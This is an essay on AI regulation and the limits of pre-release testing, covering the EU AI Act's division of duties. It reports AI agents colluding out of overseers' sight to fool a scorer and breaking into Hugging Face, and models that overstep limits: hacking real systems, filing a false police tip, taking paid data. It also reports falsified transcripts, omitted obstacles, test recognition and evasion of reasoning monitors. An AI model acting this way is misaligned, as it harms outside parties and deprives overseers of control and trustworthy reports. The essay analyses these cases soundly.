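Advice to cut out carbohydrates may be harmless for most people who ask a chatbot about losing weight, but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. Kempermann and colleagues tried to measure such differences in *Safe for Whom?*. They wrote general questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be isolated, in debt and chronically ill. A judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client.

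The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") when rated for a generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for highly vulnerable clients. The generic rating was about right, or slightly too low, for clients of low vulnerability. For clients of medium vulnerability, it was about a point too high for answers about health and roughly right for answers about money. All three models showed this pattern.

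People usually tell a chatbot something about themselves, so a second experiment added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version used the facts professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and the other used those regular chatbot users said they would most likely mention. The two lists were nearly the same, so the choice made little difference. With the added facts, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point lower than when the judge knew nothing about the client beyond the question.

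The judge was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and nobody checked its ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers. A model that has just read a list of someone's troubles may rate an answer lower regardless of its content. The experiments also used single questions, whereas a real chatbot can ask for more information or remember an earlier conversation. Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than its size, which seems right.

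In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home.

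When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some users left out important details, and some did not follow the model's correct suggestions. A developer who tested only the model would have expected it to miss the condition in about one case in 20, but its users missed it in about two out of three.

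This may be partly because doctors know how to draw the relevant facts out of a patient. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that doctors learn much of this skill from supervisors, without anyone recording it in a form a model could train on. It adds that patients with little formal education or health knowledge may therefore get systematically worse advice.

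The models in Bean and colleagues' experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at questioning patients. But a developer can't find that out by giving the models exam questions. Simulated users are a cheaper substitute for real ones, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a model released in September, includes mental health tests that use them. Bean and colleagues also tested models with simulated patients, but the results did not predict the failures they saw with real people.

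A solution during development is still possible. A law could require developers to run trials with real people, including vulnerable people, before offering medical advice. Such trials would probably catch many of the failures in these two studies. But the hospital's patients could still differ from the people in the trial, especially if the trial used healthy volunteers with imaginary symptoms, as Bean and colleagues did.

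### One sepsis alert in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is much simpler than a language model, but hospitals have run unusually thorough tests of it in use.

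Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

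Epic had not miscalculated, but the researchers objected to its definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them explains that Epic had used billing codes, which they considered imprecise and of little clinical use. Results also varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of Epic's model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

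Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model now learns from a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had started using the new version. The cut-off in the table is the score at which the model would flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis.

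| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score in time | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's tests predicted the model's AUC well, and two of the four systems recorded a higher AUC than Epic had reported. This is good evidence that a developer can learn from a failed prediction and make a better one. But every site had first tuned the model to its own patients, so the study could not show how well the model would have worked without that step.

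AUC is also a poor guide to how useful the alerts will be. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but sepsis was so rare there that four out of five flagged patients didn't have it. It ranked them less well in Oregon, where sepsis was more common and flagged patients were more likely to have it. If Epic had set a cut-off of 37 for every hospital, that cut-off would have suited Emory but missed more than the intended 40% of cases at Michigan.

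The last row of the table depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory works. Epic advises against relying on a score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, almost a third of sepsis cases met the study's definition in that first hour and had no blood count available, compared with a tenth at Emory. Epic could not have learned how long Michigan's blood counts take by changing its own tests.

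The true accuracy may be somewhat lower than the table shows, because the study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert can prompt a doctor to place. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

A developer's fix also helps only the hospitals that install it. Ninety-five healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

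### Capability that others add later

Testers measure what a model can do with the computing power, software and information they give it, but other people may give it more. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways these extra resources can let a model do more without any improvement in the model itself.

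The first is inference gain, which comes from spending more computing power while the model works on a task. For example, a technique of this kind let a small Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Repeated attempts are a simple way to see why this makes testing harder. If a model has probability *q* of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

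1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 1% of attempts. A tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 500 has a 99.3% chance of getting in. These figures assume that one failed attempt doesn't make the next more likely to fail. The attacker must also be able to tell when an attempt has worked, which is usually easy with a break-in and much harder with a recipe for a pathogen.

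Systems gain comes from the tools and software around the model. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a cyber espionage campaign. Building such a system takes expertise but far less money than training a model, and others can copy the design once they know it.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its testers didn't have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Few organisations have such assets, but a developer that has never seen the list can hardly estimate how much difference it would make.

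Goemans and colleagues think inference gain is the most promising of these gains to forecast, because researchers are finding regular relationships between computing power and performance. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate, and asset gain is difficult even to measure today. Developers can improve their tests by asking what someone with a given budget could get a model to do in a given time, though they still might not foresee everything others will try.

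Goemans and colleagues want other measures to complement the governance of models, not replace it. They take seriously the objection that the underlying model still limits what tools and computing power can add. Many of the best-known examples of such gains used leading models, including Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown, exploitable software flaw. Goemans and colleagues reply that as cheaper and open models improve, more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still depend on leading models.

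That reply is convincing, but it applies to only a few deployers. Goemans and colleagues say that most products built on AI models, such as customer-service agents and language-learning apps, do not meaningfully extend what the models can do, and that making their providers follow the safety practices of leading laboratories may not be useful. They would place more responsibility on a firm whose coding assistant, for instance, is far more capable than the model inside it, but this would not cover the retailer's email tool.

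The model can also change after testing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on a supplier's model, which the supplier may update without notice. The hospital could test its advice service in March and be running a different model in April. Requiring developers to announce changes would help, but someone would still have to repeat the hospital's tests.

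### Models that recognise a test

A language model that can tell a test from real work might behave well only in the test, like the simulated organisms that Korzekwa describes.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) records more signs that the model knew OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests, the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

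These results are hard to interpret together. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, misbehaves in a share *g* of those, and misbehaves in a share *h* of the tests it doesn't recognise. The tests then produce a misbehaviour rate of

*rg* + (1 − *r*)*h*.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, and never mistakes real work for a test. If it recognises half its tests, it will misbehave in 2.5% of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80% of its tests, that figure falls to 1%, although users of both models still see misbehaviour 5% of the time.

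GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement may still reflect real progress by OpenAI, since a model can notice a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise. The misbehaviour rate alone is not enough to tell whether the model improved or only behaved better because it noticed the test. Monitors that read the model's reasoning can help, but less so if the model is good at evading them.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. The GPT-6 Astra card describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent. The method is promising because OpenAI can compare the forecast with what the model later does. But it is a better guide to how the model will behave with OpenAI's engineers than with a hospital's patients. In an update to the card, OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish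 that a model is reliable across settings.

The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra did find one problem. In two of them, the model failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. This is a success for testing, but the fix applies only to Codex, so a hospital that used the model through the API would probably have to write its own instructions.

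An outside review of Anthropic's models gives a reason for modest confidence. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Its judgment relied less on safeguards and on alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended.

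METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

A test showing that a model can't do something gives regulators a better guide to its behaviour in use than a test in which it could have done it but didn't, because a model with the ability may use it outside the test. Evidence of inability can still mislead if the model deliberately hid the ability. METR's reassurance rests on evidence of inability, but that reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

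### What tests can establish

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If a model gives dangerous help in a laboratory, it can probably do so elsewhere, and the developer can act on that. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, describes a recent case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received early access to the model on October 26, switched to a version without the separate classifiers that block dangerous biology, and found that the model itself rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI on October 30. An updated version refused every such request, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

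Versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so users of the finished product might never have noticed the weakness. The repair still matters because it gives the model some protection if a classifier fails.

Even a test that closely resembles real use can miss rare failures. If a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would fail in about 1,000 of them. Running more trials would lower this limit, but it would not show how often the system fails in use if the trials are unlike real conversations.

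Tests before release are a better guide when a model clearly lacks a dangerous capability or when an output is harmful in any use, the cases where the context objection is weakest. Even a finding that a model lacks a capability can go out of date, so Goemans and colleagues suggest repeating such tests on released models as new techniques appear. A law could require developers to do this.

When an output would be harmful in any use, the main uncertainty is whether people will find ways of asking for it that the tester didn't try. For the hiring filter, by contrast, Karvonen and Marks found that adding an employer's details to the prompt could bring back a bias that simpler tests had missed.

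More evidence could justify relying on tests for other harms. Before a release, a developer could publish the failure rate it expects for each main use and group of users, and hospitals and employers could later report what happened. If the forecasts were accurate across many models and customers, without customers having to adjust the models first, the case for governing development alone would be much stronger. It would also help to know whether models that score better in tests cause fewer incidents in use, since a regulator who sets a pass mark assumes they do.

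Researchers could repeat Bean and colleagues' experiment on medical advice with current models to see whether simulated patients now predict how real ones fare. To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a developer could hide test tasks among ordinary requests and compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour in the laboratory. A large difference would show that the laboratory results were misleading, but a small one would be reassuring only if the model had not recognised the hidden tasks as tests.

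Some engineers already bring such evidence together in a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Lee and colleagues adapt the safety case to AI. They say its evidence can include data from operation, and they want developers to keep updating it after release. But a developer cannot collect most of that data alone. Epic could publish a forecast of its model's accuracy for every hospital that buys the model, but it would need each hospital's records to find out which patients developed sepsis.

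## The case for regulating uses alone, and harm before release

If tests before release predict so little about what will happen in a particular hospital, a legislature might regulate hospitals rather than developers. Few people openly defend governing development alone, but the use-only position has open advocates.

### Hammers and startups

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) gives the clearest version of the case for regulating only uses. Governments have long regulated what people do with technology rather than how others make it. If someone injures a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers don't write a separate code for making hammers. Likewise, the protocols that carry web pages and email came with no regulatory duties, but people who broke the law online were still held responsible.

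Perault adds that existing law already forbids most of the harm people fear from AI. Laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI, so an employer whose hiring filter discriminates has already broken the law. Enforcement may need more resources, such as technical training for prosecutors and better cooperation between agencies, but a rule about the mathematics inside a model would not provide them. Perault would accept new laws that address risks supported by evidence, if the benefits of those laws exceed their costs.

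Finally, the essay argues that the rules could reduce competition, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and startups can't. If the rules drive startups out, consumers will have fewer AI products to choose from. The essay's publisher, the venture capital firm a16z, invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to check the argument closely but not to dismiss it.

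This history leaves out cars, medicines and aircraft. Governments regulate how companies make them, mostly because the buyer can't see a fault that the maker could have found. A hammer has almost no hidden faults, but the hospital in the running example can't inspect its model's training data, so it is more like a patient taking a pill. The worry about startups is real, but thresholds like those in Anthropic's proposal and the AI Kill Switch Act can address much of it.

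Perault is right that a compliance regime for models doesn't compensate a victim of fraud. But punishing the fraudster prevents fraud only by deterrence, and how well that works depends on who the fraudster is.

### What a toolmaker can promise

In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard argues that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator could. If the law made creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. Howard would regulate applications instead, particularly in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

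Nobody can give the guarantee that Howard describes, but the law seldom requires one. A carmaker can't ensure that nobody drives its cars drunk, but it still has to fit brakes that work. A legislature could likewise require a developer to test for known dangers and repair faults it learns about, without making it liable for everything its customers do. Howard's argument is good against strict liability for misuse, but it has much less force against a duty to take reasonable care.

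### Why a general-purpose model is a poor target

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a careful case for regulating uses. Tools that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants raise similar worries about fairness and due process, so one law can sensibly cover all of them. A general-purpose model can do that screening, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, which raise worries about unsuitable material, leaked client secrets and security flaws. A single rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky.

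The properties that the uses still share are mostly technical, such as how much computing power went into training. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to measure, but they are a poor guide to harm. A threshold on computing power could miss a program that spreads misinformation but took little computing power to train, and could cover a harmless climate model. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

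Rules that name a technique also give companies a reason to switch techniques. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which can produce similar crops with risks that may be as great or greater. An AI company could similarly respond to a threshold on training compute by getting more out of less computing power.

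Wang and colleagues still do not argue for regulating uses alone. They write that none of this should exempt the companies that supply models from responsibility for downstream harm, since those companies control what they release and many others depend on them. They would also allow rules on the technology itself as a last resort, but only if general rules about conduct were impractical, the risk was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweighed its harms. One candidate is a requirement that image generators include filters against sexual images of real people.

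Much of their criticism is also about the choice of model size as a proxy. That part doesn't apply to a rule that a laboratory must keep its test agents off other companies' computers, because the rule doesn't depend on model size.

### From the context objection to use-only rules

Supporters of regulating only uses often rely on the context objection, but it doesn't fully establish their position. Even if rules about a model's design aren't enough to keep people safe, it doesn't follow that rules about its context of use would do any better alone.

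Suppose, using invented figures, that society will tolerate 10 serious errors reaching patients for every 100,000 answers from the hospital's advice service, and that a nurse who reads the answers before patients do catches nine in ten errors.

| | Nurse reads every answer | Patients get answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has repaired known faults | 4 | 40 |
| Developer has not repaired them | 25 | 250 |

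A rule allows 40 errors if it binds only the developer and 25 if it binds only the hospital. The service is acceptable only if both do their part. Adding more nurses might reduce the 25 errors to an acceptable number, but the hospital would have to keep paying to correct a problem that the developer could fix once.

A supporter of use-only rules can reply that the hospital will insist on a better model if the law holds it responsible for errors. Rules on users would then put pressure on developers through prices and contracts, without any rule on development. This is the best reply available, and it probably works for a large customer that can compare several suppliers. It works less well where customers can't tell a sound model from a faulty one, or where they have little bargaining power. Wang and colleagues describe a market in which a few suppliers have a great deal of that power.

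The reply also assumes that there is a customer. In July 2026 there wasn't one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. It intended each agent to work alone, breaking into a particular piece of software through a specified flaw. Willison (2026) recounts that the company had turned off the guardrails for the test. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could break in through the specified flaw, but the designers hadn't realised this. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found each other while doing so.

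METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. From July 8 to July 13, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

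Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and on July 11 this grew into an attack on Hugging Face in which about 700 took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR gives examples of agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway. At least one agent judged it malicious and stayed out.

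Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that OpenAI's models broke into four other organisations besides Hugging Face. None of the five was harmed by a customer's use of a product. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

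METR's account has limits, most of which METR describes itself. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

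Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, were harsher. One objected that the investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Another said the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite the same people next time, and suggested a law requiring outside investigations after serious incidents. Such a law would apply to a developer even if it had never sold the model.

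### A false tip and other unintended actions

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute had similar trouble when it tested Claude Mythos 5, a model it had not built. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The most serious case in a larger set of runs, which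 included OpenAI's models, was an agent that created fake online personas to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

All of these were hacking tests, so an agent that hacked the wrong target was still doing roughly what someone had asked. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, mostly began with ordinary work. In one, the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through its form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

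Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28 and told the police in the second week of October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement that Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes in its headline, they said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

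In another case, a Claude model that couldn't reach a university's scientific tool exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. In a third, a model helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project took data from a state agency without paying the fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

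Developers also expose their models to many people who are neither staff nor customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Claude through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on that traffic. Outside vendors vetted these people, often poorly. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, which would make it hard to establish whether anyone had exploited the gap.

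### A failure of development, or a use with a context

These incidents can be read as failures of development. The models tended to work around obstacles instead of stopping, and that tendency came from training. Anthropic tested this in September by editing the record of one of its earlier incidents to make it clearer that the target was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. A model with that habit could bring it to every customer's work. On this reading, the law should make developers contain their tests, watch their agents, correct such habits before release and report what goes wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent inquiries into the most serious cases to trace the models' "motives" to the conditions of training and deployment.

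The other reading is that running an agent in a test is itself a use, with its own context. In OpenAI's case, the users were its own researchers, the task was to break into software, the test environment had an unintended way out, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic gives this reading some support, because it considers the behaviour in its hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The British case fits this reading best, because the organisation that chose the test conditions had not trained the model. In the statistics project, a person was using Claude for work.

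If these were uses, regulating uses alone would deal with them better than it first seems. OpenAI ran agents that damaged other people's systems, so it could owe them compensation, as a factory owner could if a fire spread to the building next door. Hugging Face knows whom to sue, and OpenAI can afford to pay.

This second reading seems the more accurate account of what went wrong on the day. But defending the use-only position this way means giving up most of what its supporters wanted, because "use" would have to include testing, internal work and feedback from contractors, which together make up a large part of developing a model. Perault's contrast between how people build AI and how they use it would no longer define an area free of new rules.

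A law with a narrower definition, covering only products on sale, would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype. Howard's list of high-risk applications would also have been too narrow to cover the test on random web pages, which had nothing to do with criminal justice until the model came across a homicide case.

Relying on existing law has two further difficulties. Someone has to notice the harm before anyone can sue over it, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice the tip. A criminal case would also be hard to bring, because prosecutors usually have to show that someone meant to break into a computer. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did. A victim could still sue for negligence, and the court would then have to decide what a careful laboratory does to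 contain and monitor its agents. Enough of these rulings would give developers rules on development, but only after a number of victims had been harmed.

### Open weights and the limits of any one country's law

Use-only rules work well for some users of open-weight models. A hospital that downloads a model still has an address and a regulator, so a use rule can be enforced against it. But the rules do nothing about a criminal group abroad that downloads the same file. Wang and colleagues point out that models already cross borders easily and that publishing the weights makes jurisdictional problems worse. To make a difference to the criminal group, a law would have to apply before the developer releases the weights.

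Supporters of regulating uses alone fairly reply that rules on development also stop at national borders. A strict American law would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. If criminals can download a comparable Chinese model, holding back an American one protects few people and deprives honest users of it. This is a good argument against restricting models that are no more dangerous than those already available. It doesn't apply to a model well ahead of the rest, because delaying its release by even a few months gives others time to prepare.

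When neither development rules nor use rules reach the user, the law can still restrict things the user needs. Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators trace the "risk chain" for a harm, which includes each step from intention to damage, and identify the obstacles that AI weakens. For a biological weapon, AI can supply knowledge that once took years of training, and it may suggest accessible materials that existing controls don't cover. The attacker probably still needs a laboratory and living material, so controls on the supply of that material become more important as models improve. These controls bind companies that may not use AI at all, so they belong to neither category.

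### Users nobody can find, and users who can't pay

A developer that sells access can at least study the people who abuse it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) tracks them as numbered "Generative Threat Groups". Such a label may be enough to close an account, but a prosecutor needs a named defendant whom a court can reach. If the law puts no duties on developers, closing the account is voluntary.

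Carelessness by people with little money is a less dramatic problem and may be a more common one. Let *p* be the chance that a user's carelessness causes harm, *L* the size of the harm, *q* the chance that anyone traces it to the user, and *W* the most the user can pay. Society expects to lose *pL*, but the user expects to lose only

*p* × *q* × min(*L*, *W*).

Suppose someone with $50,000 runs an agent at home that has a 1% chance of doing $10 million of damage, and investigators have a one in five chance of tracing any damage back to the owner. The expected damage is $100,000, but the owner's expected bill is only $100. A $1,000 safeguard that removes the danger would be well worth buying for society's sake, but the owner would lose money on average by buying it. Doubling the fine wouldn't change this, because the owner still couldn't pay more than $50,000.

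The threat of prison deters some people whom fines don't, but it works better against deliberate crime than carelessness and doesn't compensate victims. Compulsory insurance would be better, since an insurer would want to see the safeguard before covering the agent. However, somebody would have to check that users were insured, and for a model behind an API the obvious candidate is the company that sells access.

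A legislature could instead let victims claim from the developer when the user can't pay. Product liability law already does something like this by holding every firm in the chain of sale liable and leaving them to settle who pays. Wang and colleagues warn that this would be slow and expensive for AI. After one firm has fine-tuned a model and another has built it into an application, a court can't easily tell which part caused the harm. Howard's objection also applies, unless the developer is liable only when it failed to take reasonable care.

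For the worst harms, suing the developer instead of the user doesn't help much. If someone used a model to start a pandemic that cost several trillion dollars, *L* would exceed *W* for the largest AI company as well as for the person at home. The threat of a lawsuit would give both too little reason to prevent the harm, so a duty to prevent it would have to take effect before anyone could sue.

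## How laws divide duties between developers and deployers

If a hospital's advice service is safe only when the developer repairs known faults and a nurse checks the answers, the law can make the developer responsible for the repairs and the hospital responsible for the checks. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These criteria often lead to the same answer. The developer controls the training data and can foresee that a language model might help someone write malware, while an employer that uses the model to screen job applicants controls whether anyone reads the rejected applications. But the criteria can conflict when, for example, a small clinic controls how patients use its service and profits from it without employing anyone who could test it.

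Countries without leading developers have another reason to divide duties. As Hacker and colleagues point out, such a country may be unable to enforce its rules against foreign developers. But it can enforce rules against its own hospitals and employers.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's "intended purpose", which RTR, an Austrian regulator, summarises as the use for which the provider intends or promotes the system. A provider is the company that puts a system or model on the market under its own name. The Act thus deals with the context objection by making the provider name a context of use before anyone else uses the system. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk purpose but not writing marketing emails, so the retailer in the running example has few duties. The recruitment-software firm has the heaviest duties. It must manage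 risks, document its hiring filter and check that the filter meets the Act's requirements.

The firm and the employer share the work of human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the firm to design the filter so that people can oversee it, including by stopping it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The firm can build other oversight measures into the product or identify ones for the employer to carry out.

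Under Article 26, the employer must follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the filter's logs for at least six months, tell workers and applicants that it is using the filter, and, under Article 86, explain certain decisions. If it has reason to think the filter is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the filter and inform the firm and the regulator.

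This is a sensible way to divide responsibility for a kill switch, because the firm can build it and the employer can see when to use it. A hospital would also need a backup.

The developer of a general-purpose model has not chosen a purpose for it, so the Act gives the developer separate duties. Article 53 requires it to keep technical documentation for regulators, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

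Developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence don't have to provide the documentation unless the model poses systemic risks. A hospital that downloads a smaller open-weight model may therefore get very little information about it.

If a developer withholds information it owes the recruitment firm, the firm can complain through a channel that opened in July 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints, so the firm may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

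### What applies in Europe now

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules through amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. The current dates in the table come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

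| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's own list, such as hiring filters | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

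The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the amendments largely cosmetic because they allow more time but keep what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

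The duties that the recruitment firm and the employer would share are all in the postponed part of the Act. For another year, the Act will therefore bind the developers of general-purpose models much more than the employers who use them. The Commission has begun to supervise those developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

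The ban on sexual images is a good example of how to divide a duty. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for making such images, or by failing to add reasonable safeguards when people can foreseeably and repeatedly make them with its system. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so a photo-editing business is not at fault if its supplier left out a filter or the software produced one by accident.

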